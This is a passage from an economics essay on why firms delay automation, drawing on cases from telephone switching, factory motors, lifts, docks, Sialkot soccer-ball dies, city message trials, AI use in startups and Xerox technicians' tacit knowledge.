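| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

The share of young women in work, a rough measure of how hard it was to hire operators, didn't predict which cities automated. Some small independent telephone companies bought Strowger's equipment early because they struggled to provide round-the-clock service at rural exchanges.

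Feigenbaum and Gross also used the census to compare staff numbers before and after the changeover in cities of up to 100,000 people, with cities that had not yet switched as the baseline and adjustments for differences in size and state. They estimate that the logarithm of operator employment fell by 0.44, which is a drop of about 36%, although their text describes it as nearly 50%. The number of clerks rose by about 10% and managers by about 9%. Exchanges employed fewer electricians and more electrical engineers, and the remaining operators were older on average, probably because the calls left to them were harder.

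These results confirm that dial service came with a wider reorganisation. They can't show that the need to reorganise had delayed it, because the staffing changes and the new switches arrived together. To explain the delay, Feigenbaum and Gross rely on the company's archives.

### The explanations AT&T makes unlikely

AT&T is a useful case because many of the usual explanations for delay don't apply to it. It could raise capital, and it made its own equipment, so no outside supplier could exploit its dependence. Its managers were sophisticated by the standards of the time. They had studied automatic switching closely, inspecting independent companies' exchanges as early as 1904 and testing the technology almost continuously from 1907. The Depression and the Second World War interrupted the programme, but too briefly to explain most of the delay.

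Regulation is a more plausible explanation for the delay. Regulators limited AT&T's return on its capital, which could have made it less interested in cutting costs. But the company could use spending on equipment to justify higher rates, and newspapers often reported a rate increase when a town switched to dial. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia did the same in 1912 and 1991. Both countries had state-run telephone services, so American regulation can't be necessary for a delay of this length.

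Feigenbaum and Gross also consider whether the problem was that operators had several duties that were hard to separate. They reject this explanation because AT&T did separate the duties, and gave the remaining ones to other workers when it installed the machines.

This evidence leaves fewer possible explanations, but it doesn't prove that interdependence was the cause. Britain and Australia also had to redesign their telephone services, but they had remote exchanges where a machine would have been slow to pay for itself, so the comparison with them fits either explanation.

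### Motors on the old shafts

Factory electrification is another standard example of linked changes. The economic historian Paul David made it well known in 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Electric motors replaced steam engines rather than workers, so we can learn little about jobs from this case, but it shows how a firm can adopt a technology and miss most of the benefit.

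In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor just below the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). If the engine broke down, the entire factory could stop.

American manufacturers probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883. Most early users replaced the engine with a motor and left the shafts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and pulleys. The mill benefited from getting its power from a dam upriver, but the looms stayed where they were. A count of electricity users in 1895 would still have included the mill.

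Manufacturers then began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could shut down one workshop while another worked late, and they typically used 20 to 25% less coal. Fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so even at the top of both ranges, the saving cut that cost by less than 1%.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could travel through space that shafts and belts had blocked. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer carried the shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The reports came from companies that had already chosen electricity and were pleased with it, so the typical gain was probably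 smaller. Still, such gains help explain why the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

Individual motors were expensive because each had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Together they needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the whole group. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929.

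David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that electrification started slowly largely because replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. This is the break-even rule applied to a building. An owner already building a new factory had to pay only the extra cost of designing it for electric motors, while the owner of a sound old mill had to pay for a whole new factory. So both could be right in the same year if only the first electrified. Electricity also became much cheaper between 1914 and 1917, and the 1920s were a good time to invest. According to a former employee whom Devine cites, a shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with a motor in 1962.

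Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to inputs of labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The improvement appeared in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright found that output per unit of capital improved most in the industries that had electrified most, but they attribute only part of the improvement to electricity. After mass immigration from Europe ended, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise their factories regardless of how the machines were powered.

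### Lift operators and the 1945 strike

AT&T's operators lost most of their work when the machines arrived, but many lift operators stayed on for years beside machinery that did much of their job. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, traces electric push-button control to a patent application of 1886. The first passenger-operated lifts served private houses, and then small blocks of flats. They suited busy offices poorly because passengers had to open and close the doors by hand, the car answered one call at a time, and it could stop level with the floor reliably only at fairly slow speeds.

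In 1925 engineers at Otis, a lift manufacturer, applied for patents on controls that could pick up everyone travelling in the same direction and coordinate several cars. As Elevator World describes them, the designs included versions with and without an operator. In the versions with one, the operator pressed the floor buttons for passengers, closed the doors and started the car, and the machinery stopped it. This resembles the "acts after approval" rung for invoices, because the car didn't leave until a person started it. The operator could also override the machinery in some ways, such as using a switch to pass floors when the car was full. In department stores, the operator also announced the goods on each floor.

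Passengers still had to close the doors on the version of the lift without an operator. Gray suggests that power-operated doors may have seemed unsafe with no operator present. Owners typically didn't use this version in buildings with heavy traffic. In smaller buildings the savings were attractive. An Otis representative estimated in 1927 that two lifts running day and night would need four operators, costing about $4,000 a year in total.

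Passengers were another obstacle to automating lifts. In an interview broadcast by New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), Gray described people walking into an early automatic lift, looking around and walking straight out to find the operator. An owner who installed one risked annoying tenants to save a modest amount in wages.

In September 1945, New York's lift operators went on strike. They and the building owners accepted arbitration on the fifth day, with thousands of workers idle, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). New Hampshire Public Radio reports that the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost New York $100 million in lost taxes. Some of those office workers may have been able to climb the stairs but unwilling to cross a picket line. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, emphasises how firmly workers in other trades respected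 picket lines and how readily they struck in sympathy.

According to the radio account, building owners demanded a change after the strike, and the lift industry set out to persuade the public to ride without an operator. If so, political risk, usually a reason not to automate, became a reason to do it, because the strike had shown New York's owners how much a strike could hurt them if they didn't automate.

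The change was still gradual. New York had 35,000 lift operators in 1950, five years after the strike, and 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president quoted in a 1963 news report republished by Realtime1960s. Rising wages or better lifts could have produced much the same decline without any strike. Separating these causes would require comparing New York with similar cities whose operators had not gone on strike.

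The 1963 report also mentions young women who refused to board an empty lift and waited until half a dozen people were inside. Some newer buildings had put television cameras in their lifts. Making passengers feel safe seems to have been an unrecognised part of the operator's job.

### A contract that limits automation

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have more power over whether their employers automate than telephone or lift operators appear to have had. Their three-day strike in October 2024 caused backlogs at 36 ports and a surge in shipping prices, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025). The strike ended after employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, taking the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. But the agreement to return to work depended on settling a dispute about automation by 15 January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The union, the International Longshoremen's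 Association, feared that semi-automated cranes would replace its members.

The two sides reached an agreement days before the deadline. Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports that the contract bars fully automated equipment and fully automated terminals, meaning ones "devoid of human interaction", for its full term. It does allow some new technology, and Husch Blackwell describes a framework for introducing machines such as semi-automated rail-mounted cranes. An anonymous source told Fortune that ports would have more freedom to modernise but would have to hire new workers when they did. Nearly 99% of the union members who voted approved the contract in February 2025, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025), and it runs until 30 September 2030.

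The pay rise gave the union more reason to ask for limits on automation, because it made members more expensive to keep. A machine that saves 1,000 hours of work a year at the top rate would have saved $39,000 under the old rate and will save $63,000 at the end of the contract. But the hiring rule reduces what a new crane saves, because the port must take on workers with it.

Port employers pay for this directly, and they may pass some of the cost on to companies that ship goods and eventually to shoppers. Each of these many companies and shoppers loses very little, so they have little reason to organise. Dockworkers, by contrast, could lose their jobs, and they can close ports on two coasts at once. Automation also hurt telephone operators, and their representatives argued the case before Congress, but AT&T went on installing switches. New York's lift operators could stop much of the city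 for a few days, but that didn't give them a say in which lift an owner bought next.

The contract is good evidence that workers can block a technology, at least for a time, but weaker evidence that the ports are giving up much. If full automation wouldn't have been profitable at most of these terminals before 2030, employers conceded something they didn't intend to use. To know what the concession cost them, we would need to know what they would have built without it.

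### How much these cases can support

Counting from a machine's invention makes the delays look longer than they were, so the table also gives a later starting point, when the technology began to suit large users.

| Technology | First patent, invention or use | Began to suit large users | Change largely complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic telephone switching | 1889 | About 1917 | 1978 |
| Electric motors in factories | 1883 | 1914–17, when electricity became cheaper | 1929 |
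| Automatic lifts in New York | 1886 | After 1925 | 1960s |

Measuring from the later date cuts the delay from 89 years to about 61 for telephones, and from 46 years to between 12 and 15 for motors. The later dates are approximate, and one could argue for others, particularly for lifts. But until a machine does the work about as well as people, a firm's choice to keep people is not puzzling. An AT&T manager who rejected automatic switching in 1905 had test results to support him. His decision can look mistaken in hindsight because automatic switching eventually replaced operators, but it was worse than they were when he rejected it.

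Ordinary costs and savings also account for much of the remaining 61 years in the telephone case. The cities that changed over between 1921 and 1925 had an average of 117,000 adults, compared with about 9,000 for those that changed between 1936 and 1940. AT&T started where the machines saved the most money and reached other places as costs fell or towns grew. The effect of interdependence is hardest to measure before 1917, because AT&T was still improving the switch while working out how to fit it into the business.

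Historians are also more likely to write about cases like these, because a technology that spreads quickly leaves little to explain and one that never becomes profitable usually disappears without a history. Feigenbaum and Gross give several examples of quick adoption. Farmers took up hybrid seed corn quickly wherever it suited local conditions, because they didn't have to farm very differently. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century. The four cases here were chosen for their delays or disputes, so they can't be used to estimate how often firms leave profitable automation unused. A fair estimate would require a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed.

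The historical cases can still help identify where a delay is likely. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest looking for a task that has become a bottleneck because many other activities depend on it. When the US Internal Revenue Service introduced computers in the 1960s, it had to create a new system of taxpayer numbers and move work from its branches to central offices. Banks, by contrast, could add software that flags suspicious card payments to their existing processes.

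An AI agent that uses the same screens and documents as a clerk may need fewer changes around it than a telephone switch did. In that respect it is more like the motor at Taftville. A company could install the agent quickly and save some money, but the larger gains may not come until someone rearranges the work, as Ford did when it eliminated the invoice.

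## Field experiments that offered firms a proven improvement

A historian can usually find out that a firm kept its old method, but not whether the new one would have been profitable there. Economists have addressed this problem by offering firms an improvement with measurable benefits and recording which firms used it.

### A better cutting die in Sialkot

The city of Sialkot in Pakistan makes about 30 million soccer balls a year, and had 135 firms making them in late 2011. The most common ball combines 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which a cutter stamps out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a hydraulic press. Pentagons leave gaps when laid side by side, so cutting them wastes 20 to 24% of the sheet, compared with about 8% for hexagons, which fit together without gaps.

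Atkin and colleagues paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but he found none. Then one of the researchers happened to watch a video of a Chinese factory where a machine cut pentagons in an unfamiliar pattern. He and an architect designed a hand-held die that copied the pattern, which they later learned was the tightest packing of pentagons known to mathematicians. The die cuts about 272 pentagons from a sheet that used to yield about 250.

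The new die reduces the total cost of a ball by about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of around 8%. It costs about $100, and the related changes to printing and stitching equipment cost about another $100. Even if owners had to pay cutters for twice as much time on pentagons, which is a cautious assumption, the median firm would save $413 a month and recover its costs in 43 days.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, with a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration. They gave another 18 firms $300 in cash and 79 firms nothing. They expected the 35 to start using the die quickly, and planned to study how it spread to the others. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it, which was the researchers' threshold for adoption. None of the firms that received cash had done so.

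One of the 79 firms that received nothing had also adopted the die. It was among the largest in the city and had ordered 32 of them, which is strong evidence that they saved money. It paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus, while more than 90% of the firms paid a piece rate, under which cutters earned less if they worked more slowly.

In later tests, cutters took about 27% longer to cut a sheet with the new die. Each sheet yielded more pentagons, so the time per pentagon rose by about 17%. If pentagons take up a third of cutting time, as the researchers assume, a cutter paid by the piece would earn about 5% less per hour. But he couldn't know that in advance, and if he feared that pentagons would take twice as long, he would have expected to lose 25% of his hourly earnings.

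An owner could have made up the difference cheaply, since cutters' pay is less than half a per cent of the typical firm's costs. Only one firm reported changing wages because of the die. Piece rates in Sialkot rarely change, and 10 of 24 firms did not change their head cutter's pay for 13 months while prices rose by 8.4% a year. When asked why they hadn't tied pay to the die, owners most often said that workers would then expect more such payments.

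The researchers also asked firms that had the free die why they weren't using it. Ten of the 18 that answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it.

An earlier change in the same trade makes this more believable. In 1994 Sialkot's firms began replacing a die that cut one pentagon at a time with one that cut two. The two-pentagon die saved no leather, but it made cutters faster, so they earned more. All 14 owners who could remember how long adoption took said six months or less, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance. Their memories were about 20 years old, but the contrast with the new die is large.

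### Paying a cutter to show the owner

In September 2013 the researchers revisited the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded each firm about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 firms chosen at random, they also explained to the owner why his workers might resist, and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, roughly a month's earnings each. To earn the money, each worker had to show the owner within a month that he could use the new die well. The cutter had to cut 272 pentagons from a sheet in three minutes.

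| | Offered the payment | Reminder only |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15 | 16 |
| Already using the die | 2 | 3 |
| Not yet using it | 13 | 13 |
| Of these, agreed to take part | 8 | – |
| Of these, adopted within six months | 5 | 0 |

Atkin and colleagues estimate that the offer raised the chance of adoption by 32 percentage points. About a year after the offer, the estimate fell to 27 points because one of the reminder-only firms had also adopted the die.

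The result depends on five firms, so chance is a reasonable worry. If those five would have adopted the die anyway, a random split of the 26 non-adopters into two equal groups would put all five in the paid group about 2% of the time. By the researchers' own test, which accounts for how they grouped the firms before assigning them, the six-month result is also very unlikely to be luck. The evidence at one year is weaker, because about 6% of possible assignments would have produced a larger effect.

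The field notes describe how the payment worked at one firm. The owner believed the new die gave only two to four extra pentagons a sheet. While he was out of the room, the cutter produced 279 in about two and a half minutes and told the researchers he could get 10 to 12 extra. When the owner came in and asked, the cutter again said two to four. The owner then had him cut a sheet, counted 275 pentagons, and later adopted the die. At another firm the cutter refused to take part because the money was "not worth all the tensions in future".

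Owners seem to have relied on this kind of advice, as the model of employees' reports predicts. Ten of 22 said they had consulted their head cutter about the die. All three owners whose cutters recommended the die adopted it, while four of the six whose cutters advised against it did not.

### Other reasons the payment might have worked

The payments seem too small to have worked just by covering the cost of switching. They totaled $320, including $50 for the owner's expenses, which is less than the median firm would save in a month. A firm would have to be very close to indifferent about the die for $320 to change its decision. The researchers simulated how many firms would be in that position if hidden costs varied widely. If owners thought the die had an even chance of working as described, the subsidy alone would have raised adoption by about 1 percentage point. An increase of even 24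 points required owners to put that chance at 1%, although they had all seen a demonstration.

A reminder can't explain the difference, because both groups got one. The money may have convinced owners that the researchers believed in the die, which is harder to rule out. Atkin and colleagues doubt this, since they had already visited each firm many times and spent far more than $320 surveying it.

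In the paid group, owners also heard an explanation of their workers' incentives, received 20 sheets to practise on, and watched a test. An owner might have acted on the explanation or the test even without the payment to his cutter, so the experiment shows only that the package as a whole worked. The best reasons to think that the conflict over pay had held adoption back are the notes from the cutting room and the history of the 1994 die.

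Nobody in Sialkot risked losing a job to the new die, which if anything needed slightly more cutting labour. A month's pay was enough to persuade most of the cutters who were offered it, because they were risking only a small part of their income. A clerk who expected matching software to replace her would probably want much more to demonstrate it to the finance director.

### Consultants in Indian textile plants

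The owners in Sialkot already had the new die, but other firms may never have heard of a better method or may not believe it applies to them. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, tested this by giving free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. The comparison plants received only a one-month diagnosis of their problems.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) describes the improvement as 38 standard management practices in areas such as quality control, inventory, staffing and sales. Many are mundane, such as recording defects or the yarn in stock. Bloom and his co-authors found that adopting the practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. The plants produced better cloth, worked more efficiently and held less inventory.

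They concluded that owners had not adopted these practices mainly for lack of information. Some had not heard of a practice, and others doubted that it would pay. Weak competition may also have allowed badly run plants to survive. However, a consultant who stays for months also brings time and persistence, and his presence makes it awkward to put things off, so the experiment can't show that a well-written handbook would have had the same effect.

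Atkin and colleagues suggest that conflicts of interest within firms could explain some of the information that owners in India lacked, because an owner relies on his employees to tell him about his plant. If so, a consultant helps partly by giving the owner a second source of information.

The improvements also partly wore off. A follow-up study nine years after the consulting (summarized by DellaVigna and colleagues) found the plants using 46% of the practices on average. Firms often said they had dropped practices because a manager had left or the directors had too little time. Practices take continued effort to maintain, even after they have paid for themselves.

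A 2011 working-paper version of the Indian study reported that owners in the plants that received consulting delegated more to their middle managers, because they had better information about what was happening. Much of this information consisted of regular records, which let an owner see the results of a decision soon after someone else had made it. He could stop approving each purchase of yarn and still notice if the stock figures looked wrong. This would explain why owners delegated more, even though Aghion and Tirole's model seems to imply the opposite, since a better-informed owner has more use for the right to overrule.

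A firm might delegate decisions to AI agents for the same reason if it keeps good records of what they do and someone reads them.

### Messages that cities tested and then stopped sending

If lack of information were the only obstacle, organisations should adopt changes that worked in their own tests. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to government services, helped 30 US cities run 73 tests. Most tested new wording for letters, emails and other messages to the public. One city sent some drivers with overdue traffic fines the usual letter and others a simpler version, then compared how many paid within three months. Across all the trials, the new messages raised the rate of the outcome the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

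The cities kept using a tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%). DellaVigna and colleagues established this by asking every department involved, over a year starting in March 2021, what it had sent since its trial. Adoption should have been easy, because city staff had helped to design the messages, the legal and communications teams had dealt with any objections before the trial, and using the better wording cost little or nothing.

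| Group of trials | Share in which the city adopted a tested message |
|---|---|
| New message did worse than the old approach | 25% |
| New message did better, but the difference could be chance | 25% |
| New message did better, and the difference was statistically significant | 30% |
| City employee who worked on the trial had left | 19% |
| City employee who worked on the trial was still there | 33% |
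| City had not sent this kind of message before | 12% |
| City already sent this kind of message | 67% |

Cities with proof that a message worked were hardly more likely to adopt it than cities without, though the first row covers only about 16 trials, so its 25% represents four cases. The size of the improvement may have mattered more. Cities adopted messages from 38% of the third of trials with the largest effects and 17% of the third with the smallest, though this difference too could be chance. The researchers had asked for predictions from 118 people, mostly academics, who expected a much wider gap of 49% against 13%.

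By far the best predictor was whether the city already sent a message of that kind. This made a difference of 55 percentage points, while the forecasters had expected 11. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the difference to organisational inertia. If a city already posts a monthly letter about unpaid fines, somebody has the job of sending it and only needs to replace the text. A letter created for the trial continues only if somebody decides to send it again and finds the staff and money. The figures support this account, because cities that dropped a new message almost always sent nothing in its place.

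The gap was much the same for online messages, so postage doesn't explain it. It also appears between trials in the same city, so it doesn't come from better-run cities having more messages already in place. Adjusting for the features that the researchers could measure left the gap at 60 points. But the existing messages weren't assigned at random. Officials may have had more faith in messages about matters they already wrote to people about, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule that out.

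The researchers also surveyed employees in cities that had found a positive result but not used it. Asked what would help most, these employees gave a high rank to decision-makers treating the change as a priority, and the lowest ranks to stronger evidence and simple reminders. If the cities had adopted all the effective messages, the targeted outcomes would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The actual improvement was about 0.9 percentage points.

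The 27% figure comes from cities, so it is a poor guide to how often a company would ignore a successful trial. A city has no owner who profits when more people pay their fines, and no rival that takes its business when it sends a bad letter. The difference between changing an existing routine and creating a new one should apply better to companies, because they also have to give somebody the job. If an accounts-payable department tests an AI agent on invoices it already processes each morning, it can leave the agent running after the test. But if the test covers work the department has never done, such as renegotiating small suppliers' terms, that work may stop when the project team leaves.

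If organisations keep changes that fit their routines, AI agents may spread quickly through existing processes, as electric motors did when factories used them to turn their old drive shafts. After a trial, the same organisations may abandon redesigns that would make better use of the agents.

### Startups that learned where others used AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from startups, which have few routines to disturb. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied 515 startups in an online programme for founders run by the business school INSEAD. It examined whether firms fail to benefit from AI because of what it calls the mapping problem, the difficulty of finding where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process.

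In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau describes an experiment in which 515 startups each received about $25,000 in credits and software, along with three hours of technical training a week. Only the content of a weekly one-hour workshop differed. The 260 startups in the control group studied standard topics such as identifying customers, while the other 255 studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI. One of these companies had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers, where an ordinary firm might have used AI only to write the reminder emails.

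The treated startups found 2.7 more uses for AI than the control group, an increase of 44%. The additional uses were mainly in product development and strategy. Both groups used AI about equally for writing and research, which suggests that founders find those uses without help.

| Outcome | Treated startups compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
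| Likelihood of gaining paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The revenue figure is the most striking result and probably the least certain. *Mapping AI into Production* reports that revenue gains were largest among the top 10% of startups, and a few unusually successful companies can change an average substantially. Suppose two groups each contain 100 startups, 90 of which earn $1,000 each. If the other ten earn $20,000 each in the first group and $46,000 each in the second, the second group's average revenue is 1.9 times the first's. Random assignment may not spread the most successful companies evenly between the groups.

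The researchers' registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), listed three main outcomes in advance: the number of AI uses; an index of progress that recorded whether the startup had launched a product, had customers, earned revenue and raised investment; and whether the startup was still operating six months after the programme. The six-month result came too late for a paper dated March 2026. Revenue on its own was a secondary outcome, so the 44% increase in AI uses has a better claim to be the main finding than the 1.9 figure for revenue.

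The blog post *The Mapping Problem*, by thinkingaides, mentions a chart in which 46.6% of treated startups and 48.1% of the control group had any revenue. If that is right, the revenue gain came from some startups earning more, rather than from more startups earning money. That is hard to reconcile with the increase in paying customers, unless some customers had signed up but not yet paid.

Most of the measurements came from founders' weekly reports, and founders who have spent an hour a week hearing about uses of AI may be quicker to recognise and report their own. Two people checked each reported use and removed duplicates, which guards against inflated reports but not against one group noticing more of its uses. Nearly all the startups stayed in the study, so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

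Besides giving founders information, the workshops explicitly urged them to apply AI across the firm and rethink how it produced things, according to the registered plan. A founder could have responded by looking harder for uses, without learning anything from the examples. Either way, the control group found fewer uses despite having the same access to the tools.

An earlier experiment in Kenya points in a similar direction. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp, based on GPT-4, and the others a standard business guide. They detected no average effect on business performance. The businesses were very different from INSEAD's startups and the model was much weaker than today's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

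The startup experiment measured adoption but not who made the decisions. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* describes one participant that built a chain of AI tools to classify tenders, check compliance and price bids. The startup went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. The study would have counted the same uses of AI whether the founder approved every price or none. It also counted completed tasks without measuring their quality or error rates, as thinkingaides points out, so a startup that handed too much over to AI could have looked very productive for the ten weeks.

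### Incentives, information, routine and knowing where to look

| Study | What the comparison group had | What was different for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sialkot, second experiment | The die, a reminder and the offer of a demonstration | Pay for demonstrating the die, and an explanation to the owner |
| Indian textile plants | A one-month diagnosis | Months of help in putting the practices to use |
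| US cities | A tested message that was new to the city | A tested message of a kind the city already sent (not assigned at random) |
| Startups | AI tools and technical training | Examples of firms that had reorganised, and encouragement to do the same |

A positive result shows that the help removed an obstacle, but others may remain. In Sialkot, eight of the 13 firms that could have responded to the payment still didn't adopt the die within six months. Five of those eight had declined to take part, so the researchers never found out whether their cutters would have changed the owner's mind. Comparing the sizes of the effects doesn't show which obstacle matters most, because a 32-point rise in adoption of one tool and a 44% rise in the number of uses are measured on different scales.

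The samples help separate the explanations. Sialkot's owners had the die and had seen it work, so not knowing about it can't explain why they passed it up. A startup's founder usually owns much of the company and decides how it works, so employees have little opportunity to mislead an owner. Founders still missed many uses of AI until somebody showed them examples. Ignorance can therefore leave a tool underused even where nobody has an interest in hiding its value.

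In a large company the two problems can occur together. The founders who attended the workshops could reorganise their firms the same week. A head of accounts payable who attended the same workshops might see where an AI agent could replace half of her department's work, but have good reason not to mention it.

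## Workplace studies of knowledge and work that nobody has written down

Even a head of accounts payable who wanted to tell the owner everything about her department would leave a lot out. She has never seen some of what her clerks do, and the clerks couldn't describe all of it if she asked.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi began *Tacit Knowing* (1962) with everyday skills such as cycling. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but usually can't say how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. Polanyi's statement of this point that people now quote, "we can know more than we can tell", is from *The Tacit Dimension*.

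Polanyi's explanation is that attending to the parts of a skill disrupts the performance, so people who are good at something rarely observe how they do it. A batter, for example, has to watch the ball while relying on the feel of the bat without attending to it, and he misses if he looks at the bat.

Recognition works in a similar way. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and identified the man only after seeing a film of him walking. Polanyi argues that medical students can't use what they read about symptoms in a textbook until they have practised at the bedside.

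He accepts that motion studies can uncover some of this knowledge by identifying movements in a skill, though learners still have to discover for themselves how to combine them. To automate a task by writing rules, a programmer needs somebody to state them, but a system that learns from examples needs only the cases and the right answers. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) describes a manufacturer with thousands of labelled examples of good and bad paintwork on car parts. A model can learn from those labels without anyone explaining how they spot a defect. A clerk's sense that an invoice looks wrong may be learnable too, if the company has kept both the invoices and her decisions.

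### Work that doesn't look like work

Clerks could easily describe some of their other unrecorded work, but nobody thinks to ask. The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People use indicators such as straining muscles or a finished product to judge whether someone is working, and the indicators change with the setting.

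Talking About Organizations, a research podcast, divides their cases into three groups. In the first, people see the product but not the worker, as when staff arrive each morning to find their desks cleaned. In the second, they see the worker but not the product, as with a clerk on the phone whose call prevents a dispute with a supplier that nobody counts. In the third, they see neither.

Much invisible work consists of dealing with the unexpected. Sociologists call this articulation work, which *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work* defines as work done in real time to get things back on track. In its example, a speaker finds that the host has forgotten the projector and quickly prints a handout. Ringing the warehouse about a missing receipt is also articulation work.

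### Xerox's technicians and their manual

Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, began studying the company's photocopier technicians in the mid-1980s and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). He first took the company's three-week course on its 1075 copier. Stewart Brand retells the study at length in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*.

Xerox had recruited many technicians trained in the armed forces. When they became scarce in the early 1980s, the company decided to use less experienced people and changed its manuals to suit them. The old manuals explained how a machine worked, while the new ones told the technician which test to run and what to do next depending on the result (Bobrow and Whalen, *Community Knowledge Sharing in Practice*, 2002). Anyone who could follow the steps was supposed to be able to repair any fault.

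To write these instructions, the writers put faults into machines in a laboratory and recorded the symptoms, so the manual couldn't cover a fault that nobody had thought of. Many such faults occurred in customers' offices. Xerox had designed the 1075 for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some customers made six or seven times as many. About half the problems came from misuse, such as loading paper with the curl facing the wrong way.

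Orr saw one technician start a repair by going through the wastepaper bin. The spoiled copies showed a different fault from the one the customer had reported. Technicians also taught customers to notice where the paper stopped and to describe what they saw, because a good description saved time on the next visit. They used the manual, but they tried to work out what each test was for. They trusted its wiring diagrams, which helped them trace a fault from one part to another.

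One story that a senior technician told his colleagues shows what the manual missed. A part called the dicorotron sometimes short-circuited, which used to burn out a circuit board. After Xerox introduced a tougher board, the machine instead shut down and displayed error code E053. For that code, the manual recommended replacing several parts, but not the dicorotron. If a technician kept running the machine until it crashed, it would occasionally display a second code, F066, and the instructions for that code led to the dicorotron. The storyteller and a colleague had spent four hours finding this out, but anyone who had heard the story could wait for the second code.

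None of the knowledge in this story is tacit in Polanyi's sense, since the technician explained it in a few sentences. The manual didn't include it because the problem didn't exist until Xerox changed the board.

Technicians exchanged such stories over breakfast, lunch and games of cribbage. Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, quotes Orr's observation that the stories were credible because listeners knew how competent the teller was. Technicians usually worked alone, so they could get credit for a difficult repair only by talking about it. Many managers at headquarters thought Orr's research showed how much paid time the technicians were wasting on chat, and some proposed saving money by cutting back the chat.

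### An expert system and a database of tips

Other researchers at the Palo Alto centre had been trying to automate the diagnosis. They built a program called Rapper that guided a technician to faults in one part of a copier, and it covered every fault that technicians could find with the standard manual. Technicians compared it to a dancing bear, which is impressive because it can dance at all. They needed little help with the written part of the job, because they already knew how to fix the common faults and diagnosis took up only a small part of an average two-hour call.

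The researchers then collected the technicians' own solutions as tips. In France, they gave 40 technicians laptops with 100 to 200 tips and compared them with 40 similar technicians who had none. After two months, the group with the tips was spending about 10% less on parts and 10% less time on repairs. The researchers matched the groups rather than assigning the laptops at random, so part of the gap may reflect who received them. But some technicians in the other group borrowed a laptop for hard repairs, which would have made the gap smaller.

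Xerox's worldwide service division refused to pay for a larger system, so the research centre and Xerox France paid for it. Olivier Raiman, who led the project, thought it frightened middle managers because it took away their role as experts on how to do the work. Within a year, more than a fifth of the 1,300 French technicians had contributed a tip that passed review. One tip was to dab white correction fluid on a back wall to make a nearby part easier to adjust. Xerox eventually extended the database, Eureka, to its technicians worldwide.

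Cox argues that Eureka left out much of what Orr had found. A database entry replaced a conversation in which people worked out the answer together, and it couldn't record the history of a particular machine or the skill of handling its users. Cox worked from published accounts and had no direct access to Xerox. He may overstate the loss, because one tip that Brand reproduces does deal with users, telling the technician to teach the customer how to check paper for curl. Still, Cox's criticism is compatible with the French trial, since the written tips could save a tenth of the repair time even if much of what the technicians knew was never written down.

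### Four reasons why knowledge is missing

| Why nobody has recorded it | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| People can't put it into words | Recognising a disease at the bedside | Many past cases with the right answers |
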